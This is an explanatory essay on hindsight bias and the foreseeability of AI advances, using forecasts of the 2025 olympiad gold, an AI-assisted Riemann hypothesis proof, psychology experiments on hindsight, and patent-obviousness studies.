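# Hindsight, the foreseeability of rapid technological progress, and counterfactual histories of AI risk awareness

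## The question and the ideas it needs

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened than one would have beforehand. Psychologists have found it in negligence trials, medical diagnoses, elections and football results. The history of technology is especially prone to it, because people nearly always write about an invention after it has worked. Forecasters made numerical forecasts of several recent advances in artificial intelligence (AI) before they happened, which provide a better check on hindsight than memory does.

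One of those advances took place at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which each country sends six school pupils to solve six very hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold. In July 2025 experimental systems from two companies, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, each scored 35 points out of 42, which was enough. Three years earlier a forecasting tournament had asked about exactly this. Its superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, had given the outcome a probability of 2.3%, and its subject experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

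Could they have avoided that surprise? One unlikely event does not refute a 2.3% forecast, since about one in 43 events given that probability should happen if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The people who built the systems had not obviously forecast better. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that a colleague asked in Wei's first week at the company when a model would win gold. Wei thought 2025 was really unlikely. In 2021, he had forecast that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a standard set of much easier competition problems, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

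Yet on the day of the announcement, one reader in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) was already writing that the headline result was "obviously going to happen" and should not change the mind of anyone who had been paying attention. Another replied by pointing to a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events, where the odds of an AI gold had been near 40% just before the news.

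### Four claims in one phrase

The statement "we could have seen it coming" conflates at least four claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to establish is that somebody predicted it. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of danger from AI, recorded a disagreement about the olympiad. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky won, although his forecast, taken at 16%, still made failure about five times as likely as success. They had agreed that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had (the logarithm of 2 to base 2 is 1). Otherwise Christiano would get about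 an eighth of a bit, because 92% is only slightly more than 84%.

Other successful predictions deserve less credit. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and independent checkers certified it the next day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz cited a July 2026 post that predicted the hypothesis would be resolved on November 21. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorems, which are among the most secure results in logic, would be overturned the following February. When enough people predict enough dates, one of them will be right, so a correct date is very weak evidence of what anyone could have known.

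From here on, *foreseeability* means how strongly the evidence available at an earlier date supported expecting what later happened. Someone can therefore give an outcome a high probability even if it wasn't foreseeable. One reader of Christiano's post gave the olympiad gold a 30% chance, much closer to what happened than the forecast of either party to the bet, but when asked for the reasoning, replied that it was mostly an intuition. Christiano remarked that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, since few people had invested in getting machines to prove theorems.

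A claim that something was foreseeable also needs a date. By the summer of 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the length of task (in human working time) AI could complete reliably was doubling every few months. Shortly after the IMO gold, a post called *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* extrapolated this trend. OpenAI's model o3 could manage tasks of about 20 minutes. It had been public for three months, and companies hold their models for perhaps six months before release, so the laboratories were about nine months ahead of it. At one doubling every three months, 20 minutes becomes 160, which is more than the average of 90 minutes per problem that olympiad contestants have, so a gold was "not unlikely".

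The argument is reasonable, and forecasters in 2022 had none of the information in it. But the calculation was made after the result was known, which may have influenced its assumptions. The post shortened the doubling time from about four months for machine-learning tasks to three months for mathematics. With a four-month doubling time, the same calculation gives roughly 95 minutes, only just over the threshold. A forecaster who didn't know the result might have made the same adjustment, but we can't tell from the post.

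Foreseeability depends on the evidence available at the time, so a person can judge it correctly and still be surprised by what happens. Just after the olympiad, Willison (2025) reproduced a comment in which the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." Such a proof arrived sixteen months later. But Litt was describing what was *clear* in July 2025, and allowed in the same comment that the remaining obstacles might be overcome soon, so the proof alone does not show that Litt misread the evidence.

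*Inevitability* is how likely an outcome was given the state of the world, whether or not anyone could have known it. A bridge with a hidden crack may be certain to fall even if no inspector could have found the crack. The opposite is *contingency*, the dependence of an outcome on events that could easily have gone otherwise. The olympiad gold was fairly contingent. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes the OpenAI effort as a long bet that three people made only a few months before the contest. The choice of problems also helped. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the five problems the systems solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything AI had managed. Both systems scored exactly the minimum for gold, so if one of the five had been harder, there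 might have been no gold that year.

However, two companies reached the same score on the same five problems, so the result did not depend on those three people. How inevitable an event looks depends largely on how it is described. It may have been nearly certain that an AI would win gold around the middle of the decade, but it was far from certain that OpenAI would do so in July 2025. The Riemann hypothesis raises the same issue. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been sharing a 900-page draft proof for months, written without any AI. The draft is unfinished and has known problems. If Masullo can repair it, a proof in roughly this period was less dependent on AI than the headlines suggested.

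The last idea is the feeling of having known. In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Roese and Vohs (2012) split it into a memory of one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), a belief about the world ("It had to happen") and a belief about one's own powers ("I knew it would happen"). They call the third "foreseeability", but this report uses that word for what past evidence supported. All three describe a person's mind after the event, and experiments show that learning the outcome readily produces them. They can still be correct. The reader who called the olympiad gold obvious seems to have bet on it earlier, when the market probability was around 20%. A bet like that is better evidence of having known than the feeling alone, though even a winning bet may have been lucky.

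### Four things to foresee

So far "it" has meant a single event, but a forecaster can be right or wrong about whether a technology is possible, when it will come, what form it will take, and how society will respond.

People often foresee that something is possible without foreseeing when it will happen. Mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, and some expected AI to help prove it one day. Thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, thought that a proof needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". Understanding AI reported that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list that includes the hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

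The International Mathematical Olympiad shows how a forecast can anticipate when an advance will come but not what form it will take. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Human experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages that a computer can check, and the computation then took two to three days. Before the 2025 contest Greg Burnham, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. He expected it to grind through five or six suitable problems and thought that such a win would show little about AI's wider abilities. DeepMind did reach gold that year, but with a different system. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the new system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language,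 within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. OpenAI's system did the same.

That was a good forecast of the date, but it was wrong about the form of the system. Many people cared about the form because a general language model that can write proofs might carry the skill over to other work in a way that a specialised theorem-prover would not. A scorecard that records only "AI gold in 2025: yes" would leave out this error, along with the fact that many forecasters had never specified which kind of system they meant.

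The *social response* is what the public, companies and governments do once they notice a technology or a danger. A forecast of this response can change it. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* notes that, unlike prime numbers, people in an economy may change what they do as soon as a forecast appears. If a central bank warns that inflation will persist, credit may tighten before the bank acts. A person might therefore predict an AI system's abilities to the month and still have no idea whether governments would ban, subsidise or ignore it.

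### Terms from the debate about AI

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, across many fields. The term is loose, which makes forecasts about AGI hard to grade. In *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, McAleese (2022) observed that it covers a range of possible systems with different strengths and weaknesses, so people might not recognise the first one when it came. His essay treated AGI as a possible "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for a rare event of huge impact that people explain afterwards as if they could have predicted it. A commenter objected that people had been predicting AGI for ages, "just not the exact shape or timing". The two views hardly conflict, because the commenter was talking about whether AGI was possible, and McAleese mostly about its date, form and effects.

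*AI safety* is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including harm their makers never intended. *Risk awareness* here means how many people take the danger of such harm seriously, who they are, and what they do about it. The number of people alone is not enough, because ten worried ministers can respond in ways that a thousand worried bystanders cannot.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, with visible steps along the way. A fast one, which some writers call "hard", might last months or less. Christiano connected the olympiad bet to takeoff speed in 2022, writing that an AI gold by 2025 would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would take it as a sign that progress is limited more by engineering effort and facts about society than by the slow, smooth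 scaling up of models.

A *counterfactual history* is a reasoned account of what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. That event is called the *point of divergence*. One very small example, mentioned above, is a history in which the three people at OpenAI never made their bet. DeepMind would presumably still have won gold, and the main change would be in who got the headlines. Larger counterfactuals are much harder to control because each change affects what other people do next.

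### What depends on the answer

The question matters in practice largely because it bears on how much warning to expect next time. Careful observers had three years' notice of an olympiad gold if the evidence of 2022 already supported expecting one, but only a few months' notice if the case became good only with the models and measurements of 2025. Suppose that certain precautions must be in place before human-level AI arrives. If many people can see it coming well in advance, somebody will probably take the urgent precautions, and those who worry early can do the most good with slow work such as building institutions. If it surprises nearly everyone, the few who worried early may be the only ones to act, and they should start with the most important precautions.

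Credit and blame depend on it too. Roese and Vohs describe a malpractice suit in which a doctor had missed a tumour on an early X-ray. A second doctor, looking at a later X-ray on which the tumour was unmistakable, testified that the first should have seen it. The later X-ray is a good guide to treating the patient now, but a bad standard for what the first doctor ought to have known. Similarly, it is sensible to trust cautious AI forecasts less after the olympiad, but unfair to call the forecasters of 2022 careless without showing what they overlooked at the time.

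The hardest question to settle is what early warnings about AI achieved. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, were writing about the dangers of AI long before a machine could attempt an olympiad problem in plain English. If those dangers were easy to foresee, others would soon have raised the alarm, and the two may have changed little beyond when the warnings came and what terms people used. But if the dangers were hard to foresee, history might have gone very differently without the early warnings. It would not necessarily have gone worse, because some people think the warnings also drew talent and money into building the systems they described.

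## How knowing the outcome changes what seems foreseeable

Most experiments on hindsight build on three that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read roughly 150-word descriptions of events they were unlikely to know. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and included facts that favored each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British struggled to find them, suffered from heat and cold, and "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

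Fischhoff split 100 students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read it with an extra sentence at the end, which gave one of four outcomes as what had really happened. Since each group got a different outcome, three of the four were reading something false. Every student then divided 100% among the four outcomes, going by the information in the passage. These were the average answers:

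| Outcome | Students who did not know what happened | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but false reports of other outcomes also raised the probabilities students gave those outcomes. Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. The probability given to the reported outcome rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%. Students who believed in different outcomes also disagreed about which facts mattered. On a seven-point scale, those who believed the British had won rated the relevance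 of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

To test whether these students had simply learned something from the outcome, Fischhoff asked a new class of 80 to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their probabilities were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who hadn't known. In this experiment, knowing the outcome made little difference for three of the four endings of the Gurkha war, now the standard illustration of the effect, and Fischhoff could think of no reason except sampling error. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome. Knowing an outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points.

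Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memory of real forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost no such surprises, which would give them little reason to forecast more cautiously.

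### How large and how reliable the effect is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Knowing the outcome therefore accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers (0.17 squared). The effect was unusually large for "almanac" questions, such as the distance between two cities. Those questions have little in common with judging whether a technology was coming.

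Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have produced conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found a clear effect. FORRT's replication database, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists that effect as 0.60 standard deviations. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The database lists a 2024 study by Pinto as a second failed replication, but its subject and reported result match the Brazilian study's so closely that the two may not be independent.

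Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people judged how likely a scientific study was to produce a particular result. They found an effect size of 0.40 among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. So the effect is probably real, but it varies too much for anyone to correct a hindsight judgement by subtracting a fixed number of points.

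### Three effects that can come apart

Some of the variation arises because researchers have measured different things under the name "hindsight bias". Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels. The lowest is errors of memory, the next is the belief that the event had to happen, and the highest is beliefs about one's own ability to foresee it. They expect the higher levels to influence the lower ones, but one level can also increase while another decreases.

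In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) played 91 adults recordings of 16 everyday situations without the endings. The listeners rated from 0 to 100 how well they expected each situation to turn out, whether they knew how it would end and whether the ending was already settled. They then heard the same stories with good or bad endings and rated them again.

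Participants' memory of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the ending they heard, which is the usual bias. But their ratings of having known the ending fell by 12.6 points, and their ratings of inevitability fell by 8.5. They found the endings more surprising than they had thought they would, yet remembered having leaned towards them. Groß and Bayen suspect that the inevitability ratings fell because the stories didn't explain why things turned out as they did.

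Conversely, people can remember their forecasts accurately and still falsely believe that the outcome was inevitable. In the dissertation *I knew it all along*, von der Beck (2018) gives the example of someone who remembers an election forecast perfectly but is still convinced that the result was bound to happen.

### Why an outcome seems obvious afterwards

Roese and Vohs trace hindsight bias to memory, the ease of explaining what happened, and motives. When people learn an outcome, the facts that fit it come to mind more readily and the others fade. In one study they describe, people who learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen thought mostly of things that matched that result.

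Hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people estimated quantities and then learned some of the true values. They remembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, even when they had learned the values only for other objects of the same kind. But their estimates for new objects improved too. They had learned about the whole domain, and could no longer distinguish their earlier beliefs from their new knowledge.

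Explanations matter most for the feeling that an event had to happen. People looking forward can accept that many causes might lead to many results, but once they know the result, they search for what produced it. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost. A surprising outcome can strengthen hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Vivid presentation can also strengthen the bias. In an experiment by Roese and others, an animation of a road accident more than doubled it compared with text and a diagram.

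People also mistake the ease of explaining an event for evidence that it was likely. Experimenters have asked some people for two explanations of what happened and others for ten. Those who gave two showed more hindsight bias, because two explanations come easily, while struggling to find ten makes the event seem hard to explain. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

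Motives can increase or reduce hindsight bias. People like to see the world as orderly, which makes events seem more predictable, but they also like to think well of themselves. Laid-off workers showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who had kept their jobs. Yet after the Israeli election of 1999, supporters of the defeated Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. One explanation is that people who feel some control over a bad outcome protect themselves by saying nobody could have foreseen it, while bystanders have no such reason to deny that it was foreseeable. If so, an executive whose company missed a new technology should describe it as much less foreseeable than a commentator who only watched it happen.

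People may show hindsight bias without knowing the outcome. In two studies, von der Beck found that a plausible guess about what had happened produced about as much bias as definite knowledge. People who are already sure how an ongoing series of events will end may therefore start to see its past as leading to that outcome.

### Remembering the right doubts at the wrong time

People seem to be especially bad at remembering when an outcome began to look likely. An *inevitability curve* plots how likely an outcome seemed at each moment as events unfolded. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow used such curves to study experts' judgements of historical near misses, and Fessel, Epstude and Roese later used them in four laboratory experiments, reported in *Hindsight bias redefined* (2009). People followed videos or short stories and judged how likely an outcome was at a series of points. They also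 judged the same points in hindsight, which gave two curves to compare.

The curve of likelihoods people recalled had much the same shape as the curve of likelihoods they had originally given. They knew that they had been unsure at the start, and they reproduced how quickly their confidence had grown, but they placed the whole curve too early by a roughly constant amount of time. Someone who first thought an outcome 70% likely after 30 seconds might recall having thought so after 25.

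For this reason Fessel and colleagues call "knew it all along" a misnomer. Their participants did not think they had always known, and asking them whether they had ever been in doubt would not have revealed the error. In one of the experiments the whole sequence lasted less than a minute, so we can't infer how large d would be over years of technical progress. But if the pattern holds there, people will remember doubting that an AI could win gold at the mathematical olympiad, but will believe their doubts ended earlier than they did, and so will overestimate how much warning they had.

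### Accounts written before and after disasters

Much of what people believe about past events comes from accounts written afterwards. Wikipedia is a good place to test such accounts for hindsight bias because it keeps old versions of its articles. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2017), in *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge*, compared articles from before and after a wide variety of events. Most showed no hindsight bias, but articles about disasters clearly did. Reading these biased articles produced a hindsight bias in people who had never heard of the event and strengthened it in people who already had one.

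In *Reading about explanations enhances perceptions of inevitability and foreseeability*, Oeberst, von der Beck and Nestler (2014) gave German and Vietnamese participants one of two versions of the Wikipedia article on the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan. One version dated from before the 2011 disaster there and the other from eight weeks after it began. Only the later version explained what had led to the accident, and its readers judged the disaster more inevitable and more foreseeable than readers of the earlier version did. Both groups already knew about the disaster, so the difference came from the explanation, not from learning the outcome. *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures* reports a further test of the two versions with 446 people from six countries.

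It is less clear that the readers of the later version were making a mistake. If the article told them about real weaknesses that engineers could have found beforehand, they had learned something about how foreseeable the accident was. But the selection of facts can still mislead readers. As von der Beck points out, Wikipedia's rules require neutral wording and reliable sources, but an author can follow both rules and still look only for facts that lead to the known outcome. Every sentence may be true, but the reader never learns how many other plants had the same weaknesses and no accident.

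Histories of technology could have the same problem, but the Wikipedia results are a reason not to assume so. People are unusually eager to explain disasters, and most articles on other subjects did not show the problem.

### What helps and what does not

Telling people about hindsight bias does not help them avoid it. In a 1977 study, Fischhoff described the bias to participants and told them to avoid it, but they showed it anyway. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might. Working in groups doesn't seem to help either. According to von der Beck, groups in earlier studies showed at least as much bias as individuals.

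Roese and Vohs recommend a method called "consider the opposite", in which people explain how things could have turned out differently. In one study, some physicians who already knew the correct diagnosis gave a reason why each of several competing diagnoses might have been correct. This reduced their hindsight bias but didn't eliminate it. The method can backfire if people try to think of too many alternatives. Someone who struggles to come up with a tenth may conclude that the alternatives were far-fetched, so Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three. Imagining a different outcome can also strengthen the bias if it suggests a neat cause for the actual one. For example, thinking "if she had trained harder, she would have won" makes the defeat look more inevitable because it explains why she lost.

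The evidence on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias is mixed. The 1991 meta-analysis found less bias in people who knew the subject, but a larger meta-analysis in 2004, with a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. Roese and Vohs suggest that the effect of expertise depends on feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while political experts get slow and ambiguous feedback. People who forecast the arrival of new technologies are probably closer to the political experts.

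Judging quickly also helps, because the bias grows with delay. A written forecast is better still, since it removes any doubt about what the forecaster said. Many scientists now register their predictions before collecting data, partly for this reason. But Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes a 2026 paper in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues complain that people have taken the need for this protection for granted. A written record also can't show whether the forecast was reasonable or the event inevitable.

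### When changing one's mind is reasonable

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that it is often perfectly rational to find an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened, although most of this research treats that revision as an error. Hedden accepts that evidence can mislead, so an event may happen even though people were right to think it unlikely. He also accepts that the outcome does not change how strongly the earlier evidence supported expecting the event. But we are often unsure how strong that support was, and the outcome is then a clue to its strength.

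Hedden defines hindsight bias with a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

P(ES > t | H) > P(ES > t)

H is the statement that the outcome occurs, for example that a train derails on a dangerous stretch of track. ES, for "evidential support", is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which an earlier person's evidence supported H. The threshold t is the level above which we would call that support strong. P is the probability that someone looking back gives to the statement in brackets, and the upright bar means "given that". The formula describes a person who is more confident that the earlier evidence strongly supported a derailment if they know the train derailed than if they don't. One can also define the bias as a rise in the person's expected value of ES when they learn H. Hedden's argument works for both definitions.

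The first reason to revise is that we seldom know everything that people knew at the time. Jurors in a case about a derailment may read expert testimony and official reports, but a long-serving railway employee had seen things that no summary contains. Evidence generally points towards the truth more often than away from it, so learning that the train derailed makes it more likely that what the employee saw pointed to danger.

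The second reason is that we may have all the evidence and still not know what it supports. Hedden imagines a person who has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has half forgotten how to do the statistics. The probability of cancer after exposure is 0.999 if the formula is written one way and 0.001 if it is written the other. The person has no idea which is right, and so is 50% confident that someone who was exposed will get the cancer. If the exposed person does get it, the first calculation was almost certainly right.

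Most philosophers accept that if a trustworthy expert tells you your evidence supports a hypothesis H more strongly than you had thought, you should become more confident of H. The laws of probability imply that if A makes B more likely, then B makes A more likely. So learning that H is true should make you more confident that your evidence supported it strongly.

### How far to revise

These arguments show that some revision is right, but the size of the revision matters just as much. Suppose you are equally unsure whether the old evidence supported an outcome to degree 0.7 or 0.3, so your expected support is the average, 0.5. Suppose also that you trust the evidence, so you would give the outcome a 70% chance if you knew the support was 0.7. Now you learn that the outcome happened.

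Among 100 such cases, 50 would have support of 0.7, and the outcome would happen in 35 of them. The other 50 would have support of 0.3, and it would happen in 15. Of the 50 cases in which the outcome happened, 35, or 70%, had the stronger evidence. Once you know the outcome happened, your expected support should therefore be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

A rise of eight points is the right response to what you have learned. Moving to 0.8 would be an error, because even complete certainty that the evidence was of the stronger kind would take you only to 0.7.

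More generally, the right increase is the variance of your estimate (a measure of how spread out the possibilities are) divided by its average. In this example, that is 0.04 divided by 0.5, or 0.08. If you know exactly how strong the evidence was, the variance is zero and you should not revise your estimate. In Hedden's cancer example, the possibilities are so far apart that the expected support should rise from 0.5 to 0.998.

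The same shift can therefore be learning in one person and bias in another, depending on how unsure they were to begin with. Fischhoff's students raised the probability of a British victory from 33.8% to 57.2%. For an average student to do this rationally, their uncertainty about what probability the passage supported would need a standard deviation of about 28 points, as if they thought it was equally likely to be 6% or 62%. That is a lot of uncertainty, but perhaps not absurd for someone who has read 150 words about an unfamiliar war. The experiment did not measure this uncertainty, so we can't tell from the results alone how much of the shift was a mistake.

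Fischhoff recognised part of this problem in 1975, granting that someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars could properly raise their estimate of a Gurkha victory after seeing them win a fifth. But Fischhoff doubted that ordinary hindsight worked this way, and later wrote in *Judgment and Decision Making* that the experiments were meant to separate the bias from genuine learning, which they only partly do. Students who read a false outcome and raised its probability became less accurate, but they did so because they trusted the experimenter. Outside the laboratory, reports of outcomes are usually true, so the same habit would often improve a person's judgement.

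*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an essay that builds on Hedden's paper, extends the argument to memories of one's own past opinions. If you are unsure how confident you were, and you think your opinions tend to be right, learning that something happened should raise your estimate of how strongly you expected it. This could excuse some of the people who misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips, but not anyone who can look up what they said. The essay also acknowledges that people may revise their estimates too far because they trust their own judgement too much.

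Better evidence of bias comes from experiments that change people's judgements without telling them anything relevant. Some experimenters vary whether they ask for two explanations or ten, and others vary the lighting in the room. Neither affects how predictable an event was. Hedden's argument can't explain these effects, so at least some hindsight bias is a real error.

Hedden concedes that people may revise too much, or for bad reasons such as self-esteem or a wish for closure. Hedden also acknowledges an objection to the second reason for revising, which is that a perfectly rational being might always know what a given body of evidence supports, and would then learn nothing about it from the outcome. Hedden doubts this, since even a flawless reasoner should allow that it might have made a mistake. But even if the objection is right, revising is still sensible for imperfect people.

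Hedden therefore worries that some remedies do harm. Courts that hide the outcome from jurors, for example, might deprive them of useful evidence about what the defendant knew. Knowing the outcome would improve jurors' judgments only if they revised their views by roughly the right amount. The same is true of officials who must decide whether an invention was obvious before anyone had made it.

When a very unlikely event happens, it can be right to multiply your estimate of how foreseeable it was and still conclude that it was hard to foresee. Suppose you thought it 90% likely that the evidence of 2022 supported an AI gold at the olympiad by 2025 to degree 0.02, and 10% likely that the degree was 0.2. Your expected degree of support was 0.038. After the gold, it should be about 0.115, which is three times as high but still far too low to call the result obvious.

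If the outcome does not happen, your expected support should fall, to 0.42 in the example with 0.7 and 0.3. This revision is easy to forget, and few people go back to look at the evidence for inventions that never arrived. Someone who studies only the successes may correctly put the support at 0.58 for those cases, but would be wrong to conclude that the evidence is usually that good. The expected support across successes and failures together is still 0.5.

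## Why inventions look obvious once they exist

Patent law has prompted experiments on hindsight about technology. In the United States, an inventor can get a patent only if the invention would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The rule exists because obvious advances will probably come without the reward of a patent. Karshtedt (2023) explains in *Nonobviousness* that officials and courts must judge obviousness as of a fixed date (now the day the inventor applied), but they usually do so long afterwards.

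Obviousness differs slightly from foreseeability, since an obvious idea may go unused because nobody wants it. But to judge either one, people have to work out how things looked before the invention existed, when they already know what was invented.

### Mandel's experiments

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reported the first experiment on hindsight in patent decisions. Law students acting as jurors read roughly a page describing a problem and the existing products and methods in the field, which lawyers call the *prior art*. The two problems, both from real lawsuits, were how to teach baseball players to pitch without individual coaching and how to give a fishing lure a salty taste. The inventors' solutions were a baseball marked with finger positions and a lure with salt mixed into its plastic.

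In *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012), one group of students did not know the solution, or whether anyone had found one. Of these students, 24% thought a solution to the baseball problem would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill, and 23% thought so for the lure. Other students read the same page with a brief description of the invention at the end. Among them, 76% called the marked baseball obvious, and 59% said the same of the salted lure.

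In *A Nonobvious Comparison*, Mandel describes the effect as larger than in other legal judgements, where hindsight had changed the decisions of 24% to 34% of mock jurors or judges. The first baseball result, a gap of 52 points, is larger. But Mandel later ran the baseball experiment again, and the combined results were 34% without the solution and 71% with it. That 37-point gap is still large but only slightly above the usual range. The same article gives the hindsight figure for the lure as 54% instead of 59%, which makes that gap 31 points.

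Mandel also gave some students an explicit warning about hindsight, based on instructions that judges read to juries, but it did not help. Students who knew the invention and called it obvious were also more confident in their answers than students who did not know it, according to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006).

A follow-up, Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007), tested two legal rules that courts had hoped would prevent hindsight, and found that neither significantly reduced its effect. One was the "suggestion test", which the main US patent appeals court used at the time. It required some suggestion, from before the invention, to combine or modify existing things in the way the inventor did (Cotropia, *Patent Law Viewed Through an Evidentiary Lens*, 2006). The other was a framework from a 1966 Supreme Court case,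 *Graham v. John Deere*, under which people decide whether an invention was obvious only after working out what the prior art contained, how the invention differed from it and the level of skill in the field.

271 Patent Blog's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) reports results for two versions of the follow-up. When the prior art did not suggest combining the existing pieces, 42% of the students who did not know the solution called it obvious, compared with 71% of those who knew it. When the prior art explicitly suggested the combination, the figures were 49% and 85%. The suggestion therefore added 7 points for students who did not know the solution and 14 points for those who did. The difference may be chance, but we would expect it if knowing the solution helps people notice which hint mattered.

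Mandel concluded that the only known remedy is to split the decision in two, so that people judge how hard the problem was before they learn the solution.

### Bias or useful information?

Lunney and Johnson doubt that these experiments measured a bias at all. They point out that Mandel asked students who did not know the invention whether "a solution" would be obvious, but asked the others whether this particular solution was. Logically, this should have made the gap between the groups smaller, because if one particular solution is obvious then a solution is obvious. In practice, it could have inflated the gap, because someone who can't think of an answer in a few minutes will probably say no, while someone who has just read the answer only has to recognise it. The change of wording is a real flaw, but the difference between finding an answer and recognising one is also much of why inventions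 look obvious afterwards, so removing it entirely would remove part of what Mandel wanted to measure.

They also object that the students knew too little, since a page of background can't give a law student the skill of a lure maker. In a real trial, the patent holder's lawyers would describe the long hours and failed attempts, and the challenger's lawyers would explain how the prior art led to the solution. Without this, the students may reasonably have treated the fact that somebody solved the problem as a clue to how hard it was, much as Hedden argues people should. The real baseball case gives this objection some support, since the jury knew the solution and still found that nobody had proved it obvious. However, challengers in federal court must prove obviousness by clear and convincing evidence, so a juror might think an invention obvious and still vote to uphold the patent.

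This objection makes Mandel's figures a poor guide to how often courts make mistakes. It matters less for everyday opinions about technology, because most people who call an invention obvious know about as much as Mandel's students did.

Lunney and Johnson's most basic objection is that bias means a departure from the true answer, and nobody knew the true answer. In both the baseball case and the lure case, the trial judge found the invention obvious and the appeals court reversed the decision, with one judge dissenting. The baseball reversal restored a jury verdict that the trial judge had overruled. Lunney and Johnson infer that obviousness was a close question in both cases, which would make the students who knew the invention more accurate than those who did not.

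That inference is weak because all of those judges also knew about the invention. If hindsight affected them as it affected the students, their divided opinions would reflect the same error. Lunney and Johnson accept that court results are an unsatisfactory standard. They would prefer to ask which answer gives inventors just enough reward to make the research worthwhile. But that is a question about economic policy, and an invention can be easy to foresee and still too expensive to develop without a patent.

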